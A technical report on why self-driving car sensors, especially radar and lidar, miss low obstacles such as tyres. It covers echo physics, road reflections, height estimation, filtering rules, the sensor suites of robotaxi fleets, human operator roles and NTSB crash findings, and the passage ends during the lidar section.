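# Sensor Blind Spots of Self-Driving Cars and How Human Operators Learn of Them

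## What each sensor measures and who watches the car

A self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates based on readings from sensors on its body. Most such cars combine cameras with radar and with lidar, a device that measures distance by laser light. Some add ultrasonic sensors, microphones or heat cameras. Every sensor has blind spots, meaning kinds of object, places or conditions in which it regularly fails to detect what is there. A whole set of sensors can have them too. The standard example is low obstacles, which are things near the road surface that a car should not drive over, such as kerbs, tyres, lost cargo and short posts. When the software misses one, the car depends on its operator, who is any person with a duty to watch or help it. The operator may sit at the wheel or in an office in another city.

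A car travelling at 50 km/h on an unlit road will take 3.6 seconds to reach a tyre lying flat in its lane 50 metres ahead. The tyre is about 65 centimetres across and 20 centimetres high.

The radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to measure distance. The shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching. A tyre lying on the road returns a faint echo, mostly from the steel in its tread. That echo is mixed with echoes from the surrounding asphalt, which approaches the car at the same speed as the tyre.

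Lidar also works by timing, but with laser pulses. Each returning pulse gives one point in space, and millions of points build up a three-dimensional picture. Schoettle (2017), in *Sensor Fusion*, put lidar's resolution at about 0.1 degrees, which leaves about 9 centimetres between neighbouring points at 50 metres. If the rows are as close together vertically, two rows of about seven points land on the tyre, with fewer returning where the black rubber absorbs the light. A single column would land on a short post 10 centimetres wide.

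A camera collects light that is already there, so on this road it depends on the headlights, and the tyre appears as a dark oval on a dark surface. Only the camera captures colour and lettering, which the car needs for traffic lights and signs. It does not measure distance directly. With a single camera, software has to infer distance from the object's apparent size, the point where the object meets the road, and the way the image changes as the car moves.

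The ultrasonic sensors, which time pulses of sound, cannot detect the tyre until it is a few metres away, when the bumper is about a third of a second from reaching it. For this reason, carmakers use them mainly for parking, and Schoettle left them out of the comparison.

Radar's coarse angular resolution matters most for small objects. Schoettle gave a range of 0.5 to 5 degrees, or roughly 45 centimetres to more than 4 metres at the tyre's distance, against less than 2 centimetres for the human eye. Those figures date from 2017, and newer radars do better. An object's material also affects whether radar detects it. In *Radar detection rate comparison through a mobile robot platform*, Expósito Jiménez, Schwarzl and Jóvai (2020) parked a robot with two automotive radars on a Hungarian proving ground and recorded for about a minute which objects each radar reported. Neither radar reported an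 empty glass bottle 25 metres straight ahead. The long-range radar reported a metal can throughout, even though it was farther away at 35 metres, while the short-range radar reported it only intermittently. The test cannot give a miss rate for a moving car, because the robot stood still and each object was placed only once.

### What the main fleets carry in late 2026

The four best-known robotaxi fleets differ most over whether cameras need company.

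| Fleet | Cameras | Lidars | Radars | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, sixth generation | 13 | 4 | 6 | microphones |
| Tesla Robotaxi | yes | none | none | sound detection |
| Zoox | yes | yes | yes | long-wave infrared; about 40 sensors in all |
| Baidu Apollo RT6 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 12 ultrasonic |

The Waymo counts come from Waymo (2024), which also claims overlapping fields of view out to 500 metres. Waymo's older Jaguar cars carry 29 cameras. When it announced driverless service with the new set, Waymo (2026) said that lidar and radar serve as backup wherever a camera's view is limited, and that short-range lidars provide exact distances close to the car.

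Tesla, by contrast, dropped radar and then the twelve ultrasonic sensors in its bumpers, as IoT World Today's *Tesla Removes Ultrasonic Sensors From Autopilot* (2022) recounts. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), written for police and fire crews, lists only cameras and sound detection on the Model Y taxis. Fortune (2026) describes the newer Cybercab's system as camera-only. If something stops the cameras on such a car from detecting a tyre, no other sensor can detect it.

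Amazon's Zoox puts its sensors in pods at the four upper corners of the vehicle. In *The robotaxi designed around you* (2025), Zoox claims overlapping coverage in all directions to more than 150 metres. Its *Aicha Evans x TED* also lists long-wave infrared sensors, which detect the heat that people and animals give off. Alvarez (2026) gives a total of 40 sensors in *Zoox updates its robotaxi ahead of planned commercial launch later this year*. Baidu's RT6 has 38 sensors, according to the company's own release, and Inside Autonomous Vehicles gives the full breakdown.

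Baidu's next model will use RoboSense lidars, which RoboSense (2026) advertises as having "zero-blind-spot coverage." There, a blind spot means a direction in which no sensor points. In this report, a tyre in full view of every sensor on the car can still be in a blind spot.

### From raw signal to action

Software turns sensor readings into driving in several steps. It first detects an object, for example from laser points that stand out from the road or a patch of the image that is not asphalt. Then it classifies the object as a car, pedestrian, debris or something else. Different sensors can share these two steps. On its previous generation of cars, Waymo (2020) used lidars around the body to detect obstacles directly ahead and cameras to help identify them. Next the software tracks the object, linking detections over time to estimate its position and speed. It then predicts where the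 object will go, though a tyre on the road will usually stay still. Last, it plans the car's path and speed. The Robot Report describes the same sequence at Zoox as perception, prediction and planning, with a detailed street map as a further input.

Some systems combine these steps. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes a Tesla that feeds its video into a neural network to identify objects, estimate their size and plan the path. The tasks are the same, but engineers can check the results at fewer points.

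If the car hits the tyre, a bystander sees one event. The cause may be any of three, and each needs a different repair.

The sensors may never have registered the tyre. Both radars in the Hungarian test failed to register the glass bottle. Software that processes the sensor data cannot recover a signal that never arrived, so the remedy is another kind of sensor, a better one, or a different mounting position.

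In other cases, the signal arrives but the software discards, mislabels or loses it. This could happen to the intermittently detected metal can, because a tracker that requires several detections in a row will treat a flickering object as noise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), in which Zoox notified the US road-safety regulator of a defect, describes a vehicle that is stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second while someone lies on the ground right beside it. In rare cases, the vehicle could lose track of that person and drive on. Zoox pointed to a separate system that detects impacts and alerts its remote staff, but that system involves a human only after contact.

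The remaining possibility is that the software recognised the tyre but chose badly, for instance by judging that the car could pass over it. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) gives the car's ground clearance as 144 millimetres. A flat steel plate is over-drivable, meaning that a car can safely pass over it. A timber beam 10 centimetres high fits under the body but not under a wheel, and a tyre 20 centimetres high fits under neither. A car can therefore detect an object correctly and still hit it because its height estimate is wrong by about 10 centimetres.

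Engineers can separate these cases only with the recorded sensor data. If the lidar log contains a cluster of points where the tyre lay, the lidar detected it, and the engineers can look for the fault in the software. If a test programme keeps only the car's final list of objects, its engineers cannot make that distinction and may retrain software to fix a hardware fault.

### Misses and false alarms

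The system discards some signals because most of what stands out from the road is harmless. A miss occurs when the system fails to detect a real obstacle or discards its signal, and a false alarm occurs when it reacts to an obstacle that is not there or does not matter. With a given set of sensors and software, reducing one type of error increases the other.

Whether the car should brake for a detection depends on *p*, the probability that the obstacle is real; *M*, how bad a miss would be; and *F*, how bad a false alarm would be. Braking is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If hitting the object is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever *p* is above 1 per cent.

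A car that brakes at almost anything will often brake for nothing. Suppose it passes 1,000 harmless patches, shadows and drain covers for every real obstacle, and the software wrongly brakes for one in a hundred of them. It will then brake needlessly ten times for every real obstacle. This can hurt people too, because the driver behind has no reason to expect it. The typical result is a rear-end crash, though the crash alone does not show whether the car in front braked for a shadow or for a child. When NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox after two collisions in which the vehicles were driving themselves, it included both rear-end scenarios and behaviour around people in crosswalks.

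How much a second sensor helps depends on the rule for combining the two. Suppose each sensor misses 10 per cent of obstacles and gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of harmless things, and their errors are unrelated. If either sensor can trigger braking, misses fall to 1 per cent and false alarms rise to about 2 per cent. If both must agree, false alarms nearly vanish, but misses rise to 19 per cent, more than with one sensor alone. A car with three kinds of sensor can therefore miss a tyre that one of them detected.

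The assumption that errors are unrelated is also the weak point. According to Schoettle, heavy rain, snow and fog hamper both cameras and lidar, while dirt or ice on the car and dense traffic hamper cameras, lidar and radar. One can add the tyre, which is small for the lidar, reflects radar weakly and looks dark to the camera.

### Who watches the car

A sensor's miss matters more when nobody is there to catch it. SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must supervise at all times. At Level 4, the system drives without supervision within set conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather, and must stop the car safely if it cannot go on.

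A car's automation level describes how driving duties are divided between the car and a human, and someone may still ride along. The Next Web's *Baidu’s Apollo Go robotaxi wins Level 4 approval in Switzerland* (2026) reports that Baidu's RT6 has a Level 4 permit for trials in eastern Switzerland, with a safety operator still in each car.

| Operator | Where | What the person can see | What the person can do |
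|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver | driving seat of a car under test | the road; often a display of what the software detects | steer or brake at any moment |
| Safety monitor | in the car, not always at the wheel | the road | stop the car; drive it only if controls are within reach |
| Supervising owner | driving seat of a Level 2 car | the road and the car's screen | the same as a test driver, usually without the training |
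| Remote assistant | an operations centre | camera images and data from the car | answer the car's questions or suggest a path |
| Teleoperator | a remote driving station | live video, with some delay | steer, accelerate and brake |

A takeover by any of these people, or a decision by the system to stop driving itself, is a disengagement.

The supervising owner has the most demanding duty and the least preparation. Tesla's *About Autopilot* requires the owner to keep both eyes on the road, stay ready to act at once, and never depend on the system to slow the car adequately. The screen shows a message if something blocks or blinds a camera, but it cannot warn of a tyre that a clean camera failed to detect, because the car has no record of missing anything. Only the owner's eyesight protects against such a silent miss.

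Remote staff usually join when the car asks for help or after something has happened. According to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), remote operators can end autonomous mode, open the doors, speak to people outside and read battery diagnostics. Tesla's plan for emergency crews goes further by letting a representative move a stopped taxi remotely. After an event such as a collision, the taxi cannot resume driving itself until a representative has reviewed the incident. These powers do not help with a tyre in the road that the car has not detected. A passenger who sees the tyre cannot steer round it in a Cybercab or a Zoox, because neither has a steering wheel.

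### Known and unknown hazards

A car can fail to detect a tyre on the road even when nothing in it is broken. The standard ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a dead sensor or a crashed computer. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as built but whose design is inadequate for the conditions on the road. The glass bottle case falls under ISO 21448 because both radars were working.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous, meaning the car may behave dangerously in them, and by whether the developers know about them. Developers can do something about a known hazardous scenario, but nobody at the company has yet thought of or encountered an unknown one. The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups, first by finding unknown hazards through analysis, testing and driving, then by making the known ones safe.

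In the standard, a triggering condition is the specific feature of a scenario that starts the chain of events towards hazardous behaviour. Poor detection of dark objects is a permanent weakness of a camera system, and a black tyre on an unlit road is a triggering condition for it. The distinction matters for testing because a team that records only "the car missed a tyre" does not know whether the trigger was the tyre's colour, its height, the darkness or the combination, and so cannot tell which other objects the car will miss for the same reason.

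Once a hazard is known, developers can improve the system, warn the operator, or keep the car away from the triggering condition. Zoox, for example, bars its driverless vehicles from paved roads obscured by sand, gravel, leaves or other debris. That rule works for a street covered in gravel, which someone can report or the vehicle can recognise. The rule still allows driving on a clean road with a single tyre on it, so the vehicle has to detect the tyre.

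## Why radar misses low obstacles

Radar often fails to report a single tyre on a clean road, because the tyre's echo is weak and the surrounding asphalt approaches at the same speed. A reflection off the asphalt can also cancel part of the echo, and a car's radar antenna is too small to measure the tyre's height. These effects degrade the signal but do not remove it. The miss often comes from the software, which discards doubtful echoes so that the car does not brake for bridges and drain covers.

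Radar can detect some low and stationary objects, contrary to a common claim. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, reviewed research, test campaigns, manuals and standards for car radar and concluded that radar detects stationary objects well, but that software often ignores those detections. They also list drinks cans as a typical cause of false braking, which means radar can detect them. However, they cite earlier work in which radar completely missed small objects just above the road, such as screws.

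### Echo strength

Radio waves spread out as they travel, so the power that reaches an object falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads out again on its way back. The power that the radar receives therefore varies as

*P* ∝ *σ* / *R*⁴

where *R* is the distance and *σ* is the radar cross-section, a measure in square metres of how strongly an object reflects waves back towards the radar. At twice the distance, the echo is 16 times weaker. It also follows that the greatest distance at which a radar can detect something grows only with the fourth root of the cross-section. An object with a tenth of the cross-section is detectable at about 56 per cent of the distance.

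An obstacle's shape can affect how well radar detects it more than its size does. *Cell-Free Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026) gives the radar cross-section of a metal sphere as π*r*² and that of a flat metal plate facing the radar as 4π*A*²/λ², where *r* is the sphere's radius, *A* is the plate's area and λ is the wavelength. Most car radars work near 77 GHz, where the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres. At that wavelength, a metal ball 10 centimetres across has a cross-section of 0.008 square metres, while a square plate of the same width has one of 83 square metres. The plate returns about ten thousand times as much power, so a radar could detect it from about ten times as far away. However, if the plate tilts by little more than one degree, almost all of that reflection misses the radar. A steel plate lying flat on the road reflects most of the wave forward, away from the car.

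An obstacle's material also affects how well radar detects it. Metals reflect radio waves strongly, while wood, plastic and rubber absorb much of the wave or let it through. In *mmWave Radar Sensors*, Nguyen (2018) tested this for the chip maker Texas Instruments. The tester placed each object on the ground, mostly in places like empty car parks, and moved it away in steps until a small evaluation radar no longer detected it.

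| Object on the ground | Farthest distance at which the radar reported it |
|---|---|
| Person | 40 m |
| Metal chair | 30 m |
| Soda can | 30 m |
| Wooden chair | 20 m |
| Plastic chair | 10 m |
| Paper cup of coffee | 10 m |
| Small dog | 5 m |

The can was detectable at three times the distance of the paper cup, so by the fourth-power law its echo must be about 80 times as strong. The wooden chair's echo is about a fifth as strong as the metal chair's. These ratios are rough because distance was measured in 10-metre steps at that range. The absolute distances do not apply to a car, since a production radar has more power and better antennas, while a real road has more competing echoes than an empty car park. The materials should rank in the same order for any radar.

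The table has no entry for rubber, and good figures for tyres are scarce. In *Radar cross section measurement of road debris in 79 GHz-band*, Yamada, Shibao and Kajiwara (2021) measured 11 typical pieces of debris and knew of no earlier report of such measurements. In *Radar Cross Section Analysis for Road Debris in Automotive FMCW Radar*, Rutz, Rasshofer and Biebl (2024) still found that little was known about how debris appears to modern car radar, although debris accounts for about 35,000 crashes a year in the United States. Testers who need the cross-section of a tyre, a pallet or a ladder will probably have to measure it themselves, from several angles.

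### Reflection off the road

A radar in the front bumper sends waves straight to an object and also down to the road, where they bounce on towards the object. The echo returns by the same two routes. For a radar at height *h*ᵣ and an object at height *h*ₜ, the reflected route is longer than the direct one by about

2 · *h*ᵣ · *h*ₜ / *R*

For very low objects, this difference is a small fraction of a wavelength, too little to cause cancellation by itself. But a smooth road reverses the wave when it reflects it at such a flat angle, so that crests become troughs. The two waves then arrive almost exactly opposed and nearly cancel.

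Kohnert, Vogt and Stolle (2023), in *FMCW Radar Height Estimation of Moving Vehicles by Analyzing Multipath Reflections*, work out the effect for the whole trip there and back. If the road reverses the wave completely and absorbs nothing, the received power changes by a factor of

16 · sin⁴(2π · *h*ᵣ · *h*ₜ / (λ · *R*))

compared with the same object in empty space. Suppose that the radar is 0.5 metres above the road and the reflecting part of the object is 5 centimetres above it. At 100 metres, the two routes differ by half a millimetre, about an eighth of a wavelength, and the expression inside the sine is 0.40. The factor is then 0.38, a loss of about 4 decibels. At 200 metres, the factor is 0.026, a loss of about 16 decibels, which leaves one fortieth of the power.

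| Distance to a reflecting point 5 cm high | Change in the echo due to the road |
|---|---|
| 200 m | 16 dB weaker |
| 100 m | 4 dB weaker |
| 77 m | none |
| 50 m | 6 dB stronger |
| 26 m | 12 dB stronger |
| 13 m | almost complete cancellation |

These losses come on top of the fourth-power law. Between 100 and 200 metres, spreading weakens the echo by a factor of 16 and the road weakens it by almost 15 more, for a total factor of about 240. Closer in, the road strengthens the echo, because the wave it reflects and reverses travels half a wavelength farther than the direct wave and so arrives in phase with it.

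The result depends strongly on height. At 100 metres, a point 2.5 centimetres above the road loses 16 decibels, while a point 10 centimetres up, halfway up a tyre lying on its side, gains 6. At 50 metres, the higher point gains the maximum of 12 decibels. Cancellation is therefore a poor explanation for a radar missing a tyre 50 metres ahead, though it is a good one for missing a thin bar at a distance.

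Real roads weaken the pattern. Asphalt reflects only part of the wave, and if it reflected half the amplitude, the loss at 200 metres would be about 10 decibels instead of 16. Scholtes and Eckstein report that the fine texture of the surface hardly matters at such shallow angles, but that unevenness weakens the reflection, crests spread the wave out, and dips focus it. Objects also reflect from many points at different heights, which blurs the pattern further. Still, the echo from a low object can rise and fall by large factors as the car approaches, so a measurement at one distance is a poor guide to the echo at others.

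Mounting the radar higher moves the zone of cancellation farther away because the path difference grows with *h*ᵣ. But Scholtes and Eckstein note that a radar mounted too high may fail to detect flat objects, while one mounted too low is more affected by road reflections.

### Speed relative to the road

Common modern car radars measure speed to within about 0.05 metres per second, according to *Making Radar Detections Safe for Autonomous Driving* (Brühl, Ewecker and colleagues, 2024). This accuracy allows a radar to pick out a weak echo among strong ones. The radar sorts echoes into cells by distance, direction and closing speed. A vehicle ahead driving at 30 km/h has a closing speed 30 km/h lower than the road's, so its echo lands in a cell with few others.

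Closing speed cannot separate a still object, such as a tyre on the road, from the road surface or from a bridge ahead. At 50 km/h, the car closes on the tyre, and on the asphalt in front of and behind it, at 13.9 metres per second. It closes a little more slowly on things to the side, because it is not heading straight for them, but the difference reaches 0.05 metres per second only about 5 degrees off the car's line. At 50 metres, that is more than 4 metres to the side, outside the lane. The closing speed of a bridge 5 metres above the road and 100 metres ahead differs from the tyre's by less than 2 centimetres per second.

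This also limits research on cleaning up radar data. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021), by Kopp, Kellner and colleagues from Ulm University and BMW, describes software that recognises clutter, meaning detections that match no real object. They restricted it to moving detections because, they explain, nobody can tell from the data whether a stationary one is an artefact or an ordinary reflection from the ground.

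### Height

Radar needs speed to tell a tyre from the road because it cannot measure height precisely. Elevation resolution is the smallest difference in vertical angle at which a sensor can tell two objects apart. An object 15 centimetres high at 100 metres spans 0.09 degrees, but a radar with an elevation resolution of 1 degree cannot separate objects less than 1.75 metres apart in height at that distance.

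The height of a radar's antenna limits its vertical resolution. As a rule of thumb, the resolution in radians is the wavelength divided by the antenna's height. To resolve 0.09 degrees at 77 GHz, an antenna would have to be about 2.6 metres tall, which is taller than the car. *Height estimation for automotive MIMO radar with group-sparse reconstruction* (Simoni, Mateos-Núñez and colleagues, 2019) gives 10 to 11 centimetres as the typical maximum space for a car radar, which yields a resolution of a little over 2 degrees. Arrays that combine separate transmitting and receiving antennas can roughly halve that angle. Older car radars measure distance, horizontal direction and speed but not elevation, so a tyre, a drain cover and a bridge at the same distance can produce the same entry in the list of detections.

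Even with a perfect measurement of vertical angle, calculating an object's height above the road requires the shape of the road ahead. If the road starts to climb at 3 per cent just in front of the car, its surface is 3 metres higher after 100 metres, and an echo from the asphalt appears at the height of a van's roof. When the car brakes and its nose dips by 1 degree, every object at that distance appears 1.75 metres higher.

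Manufacturers' figures for a radar's resolution and accuracy are easy to confuse. A radar can measure the angle of a strong, isolated reflector much more finely than its resolution suggests, but it loses that precision when two echoes share a resolution cell, as those of a tyre and the asphalt beneath it do. The road reflection adds another error by making the object appear to have a mirror image below the surface. At a distance, the radar cannot separate the object from its image, and its height estimate shifts between them.

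### How filtering turns a weak signal into a miss

The radar first compares the power in each cell with that in neighbouring cells and reports only peaks that stand well above them. This keeps the number of false detections steady as the background changes, but it removes echoes that are about as strong as those from the surrounding road. Software then filters the remaining detections. Kopp and colleagues, for example, discard any detection whose radar cross-section is below a minimum that varies with distance. According to Brühl and colleagues, the usual approach is to keep strong reflections and accept the loss of weak ones in return for few false alarms. They consider this inadequate for a system that must guarantee a very low rate of failure, because no driver is there to notice what the radar discards.

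Stationary-object filtering discards even strong radar returns if they come from things that do not move. According to Scholtes and Eckstein, this applies especially to objects that the radar has not previously tracked in motion. The rule is sensible for following traffic, because the radar has already tracked a car in motion before it brakes to a standstill, so the software keeps it in the list. But the software ignores a sign gantry, a kerb, or lost cargo that reached the road before the car arrived, because the radar never tracked them in motion. A test with a target vehicle therefore probes this filter only if the vehicle is parked from the start, not if it drives ahead and then stops.

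The filter is meant to prevent false braking. Scholtes and Eckstein cite an analysis by comma.ai, a driver-assistance software company, of ten automatic brakings in which the driver had not intervened. Overhead structures caused two, a plastic container on the road caused one, and a metal plate caused another. Metal plates cause enough trouble that US tests of automatic braking use one to check for false alarms. The same review cites a 2019 survey in which Tesla owners complained that cars braked for overhead structures and failed to brake for stationary vehicles.

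Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) is unusually frank about the dilemma for a carmaker. Radar had supplemented the camera, and Tesla wanted it to be able to trigger braking by itself. The post explains that a discarded soda can whose concave bottom faces the car reflects radar like a dish and can appear "to be a large and dangerous obstacle." It also says that wood and painted plastic are almost as transparent to radar as glass. Nguyen's measurements support the claim about the can but not the one about wood, since the wooden chair was detectable at two thirds of the metal chair's distance. Comma.ai's plastic container was plainly not transparent either.

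Tesla's remedy included new software that extracted six times as many radar objects from the same hardware and compared snapshots taken a tenth of a second apart to filter out spurious reflections. To handle signs and bridges, Tesla's cars recorded where the radar detected something stationary. If several cars drove past it safely, Tesla added the spot to a list of places where cars should not brake. The list can handle fixed objects such as gantries and drain covers, but it doesn't help with an object that has just fallen off a lorry.

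Once false alarms were rare enough, cars were to brake mildly on radar alone, increasing to full force when a collision was about 99.99 per cent certain. Under the rule given earlier, braking is worthwhile when the probability of a collision exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), so waiting until 99.99 per cent to brake fully makes sense if a false alarm is about 10,000 times as bad as a miss. Hardly anyone would accept that trade for a car without a driver. It is understandable for a Level 2 car, whose maker assumes that the supervising owner will brake in time, but such a filter leaves much of the work of avoiding collisions to the owner.

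### Crashes into stopped vehicles

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, has examined crashes in which that assumption failed. The obstacles were full-size vehicles, so weak echoes and cancellation can explain little about these crashes. That leaves the later processing steps, which also apply to low obstacles.

The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* describes a crash in Culver City, California, in January 2018. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following a larger vehicle at about 34 km/h. When that vehicle changed lanes, a fire truck was standing diagonally across the lane ahead. With no vehicle left to follow, the Tesla accelerated towards its set speed of 129 km/h. It detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact, when the truck was about 7 metres away, and warned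 the driver. It hit the truck at 50 km/h without braking, and nobody was injured.

The truck had been exposed for three to four seconds. The recorded speeds put it roughly 35 to 45 metres away when the lane cleared. At that distance, a car radar should receive a strong echo from so much metal, even at an angle. Tesla told the investigators that automatic emergency braking needed the radar and the camera to agree, and that unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent recognition. The investigators had no camera data, so the record does not establish which sensor or rule held the system back. It does show that emergency braking in this car still needed the camera to agree with the radar sixteen months after the post about radar as a primary sensor.

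The pattern recurred six years later in another make. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two night-time crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, a vehicle ahead of a Ford Mustang Mach-E swerved round a stopped car. Moments later the Ford, using the hands-free BlueCruise system, hit the stopped car without the driver or the system braking. The Fords were travelling at 120 and 117 km/h. The two crashes killed three people.

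The NTSB concluded that the cars' collision avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark. That finding concerns the whole system, not radar specifically. The drivers also contributed. The San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's screen, and the Philadelphia driver was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone. The NTSB found that the Philadelphia car's systems would have been more likely to warn sooner or soften the impact at the posted 72 km/h. A recent US safety standard covers such scenarios, and carmakers had long acknowledged in their manuals that the systems have this weakness.

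### Estimating height from the echo

If software could tell which stationary objects are too tall to drive over and too low to drive under, it would not need to discard them all. Researchers have tried to measure height without a taller antenna, mostly by using radar reflections off the road.

As the car approaches, the path difference between the direct and the reflected wave grows, and the echo swings between strong and weak. The higher the object, the faster the swings, so the number of swings gives the height. Between 160 and 80 metres, a radar 0.5 metres above the road would record about eight swings from a bridge 5 metres up, but only a sixth of one from a point 10 centimetres up. This is why engineers have successfully used the method to recognise bridges. Simoni and colleagues write that it fails for small, distant objects partly because less than one full cycle is too little to measure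 a frequency from.

Kohnert and colleagues drove a radar slowly away from a metal corner reflector on a pole. The reflector has three faces at right angles that send the wave straight back, and the one they used returns as strong an echo as a metal ball at least 50 metres across. With the radar 1.3 metres above the road, their formula gives a height resolution of about 24 centimetres. For a radar at bumper height, it gives about 60 centimetres, three times the height of a tyre on its side. The method suited their purpose of telling cars from trucks at the roadside.

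Another method uses an array of antennas at different heights, which receive the direct and reflected waves with slightly different timing. Simoni and colleagues calculate the pattern that a reflector at each possible height would produce across the array, then look for the heights that best fit the measurements. They combine readings along the car's path and estimate how strongly the road reflects at the same time. In simulations, this beat the swing-counting methods except at very low signal strength, and it also worked with two reflectors at once. The method assumes a flat road, so a road that sags or rises by a few centimetres over 100 metres introduces an error as large as the obstacle.

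*Automotive Elevation Mapping with Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2025) describes a method that combines echoes from successive positions of the moving radar as if they came from one long antenna, then compares the results from antennas at different heights. The method works best for objects to the side, because the angle to an object straight ahead hardly changes as the car approaches.

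| Method | Test | Distance | True heights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swings in the echo (Kohnert and colleagues) | corner reflector outdoors, moving car | 80–160 m | 0–2.5 m | estimates off by about 20–30 cm |
| Antenna array (Simoni and colleagues) | simulation only | 80–160 m | 0.1–1.35 m | mostly within 5 cm when the signal is strong enough |
| Synthetic aperture (2025) | corner reflectors in a test chamber | indoors | 5, 33 and 63 cm | 6.4, 33.9 and 62.8 cm |
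| Earlier parking methods, as Simoni and colleagues list them | kerbs, cans, poles | 1–5 m | low to medium | classification of objects and estimates of height |

*Enhanced Radar Perception via Multi-Task Learning* (2024) also reports that researchers have estimated the heights of real kerbs and bricks from the geometry between sensor and object, and that one group used direct and indirect reflections to tell which objects a car can drive over. The table's successes with real low objects come from parking distances, while its long-range successes come from simulations or from reflectors built to return as much power as possible. Simoni and colleagues argue that a car at high speed has to decide at more than 80 metres. Neither kind of result shows that radar can measure the height of a tyre or a plank at that distance.

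### What imaging radar improves

Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, uses many more antennas, some of them at different heights, to measure elevation as well as distance, horizontal direction and speed. *Road Boundary Detection Using 4D mmWave Radar for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the added elevation data markedly improves the radar's ability to tell objects apart. It describes using such a radar to find fences, bushes and roadblocks along the edge of the road, which a conventional filter would tend to discard because they are stationary.

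Radar that measures elevation helps mainly with overhead structures. At 100 metres, a bridge 5 metres above the road is about 2.6 degrees above a bumper radar. A sensor with a resolution of 1 degree can separate it from anything on the road surface, so software no longer has to filter out stationary objects in order to drive under bridges. This was one of the strongest reasons for the filter. The gain for low obstacles is much smaller. The same sensor can separate the top of a tyre 20 centimetres high from the road at its foot only within about 11 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.8 seconds. At longer range, a tyre and a drain cover look much alike to the radar, and the software has to rely on other clues, such as how the strength of the echo changes.

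Independent measurements suggest that antenna size is the constraint. *On the Characterization and Limits of 4D Radar for Aided Inertial Navigation* (2026) tested a commercial 4D radar on a corner reflector with 75-millimetre sides in a motion-capture arena, where cameras tracked the exact position of both. The radar's errors closely matched the theoretical values, though they were slightly larger in the vertical measurement. Better calibration will not help such a radar much, because it already performs about as well as its design allows. The test is a best case because it used a strong target with no road beneath it.

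*Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026) still lists strong clutter from road surfaces and guardrails, along with ghost reflections, as a critical challenge for 4D radar. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, describes the radar's returns as sparse and uneven. It also warns that algorithms trained on one radar may learn the quirks of its processing, because manufacturers use different antenna layouts, thresholds and proprietary software. A team that changes its radar supplier should therefore expect to repeat its tests for low obstacles, even if the new sensor has better specifications.

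Some of the improvement may come from discarding less data. Huang, Prabhakara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar*, recorded 29 hours of unprocessed radar data together with lidar and camera data, and trained a neural network to reconstruct the surroundings from the radar alone. When they first applied the standard threshold, which deletes weak echoes, performance fell as much as if they had thrown away more than nine tenths of the training data. The weak echoes therefore contain usable information, which is another reason to keep the raw recordings.

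The network is still far from accurate enough to measure a tyre. The radar was an inexpensive single-chip model with an angular resolution of about 15 degrees. The recordings came from people walking and cycling in fair weather, with a range of at most 22 metres. On the bicycle runs, the reconstructed surfaces were on average about 1.5 metres from their positions in the lidar data.

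## What lidar, cameras and close-range sensors miss

Lidar measures the position of a surface to within centimetres, and at 50 metres it usually finds the tyre that radar cannot distinguish from the road. Farther out, the gaps between its laser beams become as large as the tyre, and software may then delete the few points that still land on it.

### How many laser rows land on an obstacle

Car lidars typically scan in rows, one above another. If the angle between rows is *δ* in radians, an upright obstacle of height *h* at distance *R* catches on average

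*h* / (*R* · *δ*)

rows. An angle of 0.1 degrees is 0.00175 radians, which gives these figures for an obstacle 15 centimetres high:

| Distance | Gap between rows | Rows that land on the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 9 cm | one or two |
| 100 m | 17 cm | one, or none in 14% of positions |
| 150 m | 26 cm | one, or none in 43% of positions |
| 200 m | 35 cm | one, or none in 57% of positions |

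A car at 110 km/h needs about 93 metres to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At that speed, the software therefore has to recognise the obstacle from a single row of lidar points. If the points are as close together sideways as the rows are vertically, two or three of them land on a box 40 centimetres wide. The rows also shift over the box as the car approaches, so it can appear in one scan and vanish from the next.

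Combining several scans gives more points but takes time. Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AevaScenes* that five scans take half a second, in which a car at 97 km/h travels 13 metres. Their dataset of long-range recordings comes mostly from the lidar maker Aeva. They report that a typical labelled object in older public datasets has fewer than ten points beyond about 150 metres, while their own six lidars record 13 to 15 points between 200 and 400 metres. Their benchmark leaves out any object with fewer than five points. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms on cars and pedestrians, but it excludes low obstacles such as tyres at the distances where they are hardest to detect, so a good score is not evidence that a system detects them.

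Aeva's lidars also measure closing speed, as radar does. With that information, one detection algorithm's score for pedestrians more than 200 metres away rose from 0 to 42 out of 100. Closing speed does not help detect a tyre lying on the road, because the tyre and the asphalt approach the car at the same speed. It also does not single out a person walking straight across the beam, because that movement does not change the person's distance from the car.

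### Ground removal

Many of the points in a scan land on the road, so software commonly removes the road before it looks for objects. It estimates the road surface and deletes every point less than a set height above it. A threshold of 20 centimetres deletes the box and the tyre on its side, however many points landed on them. As with stationary-object filtering in radar, the sensor detects the object, but a rule meant to prevent false alarms discards the data.

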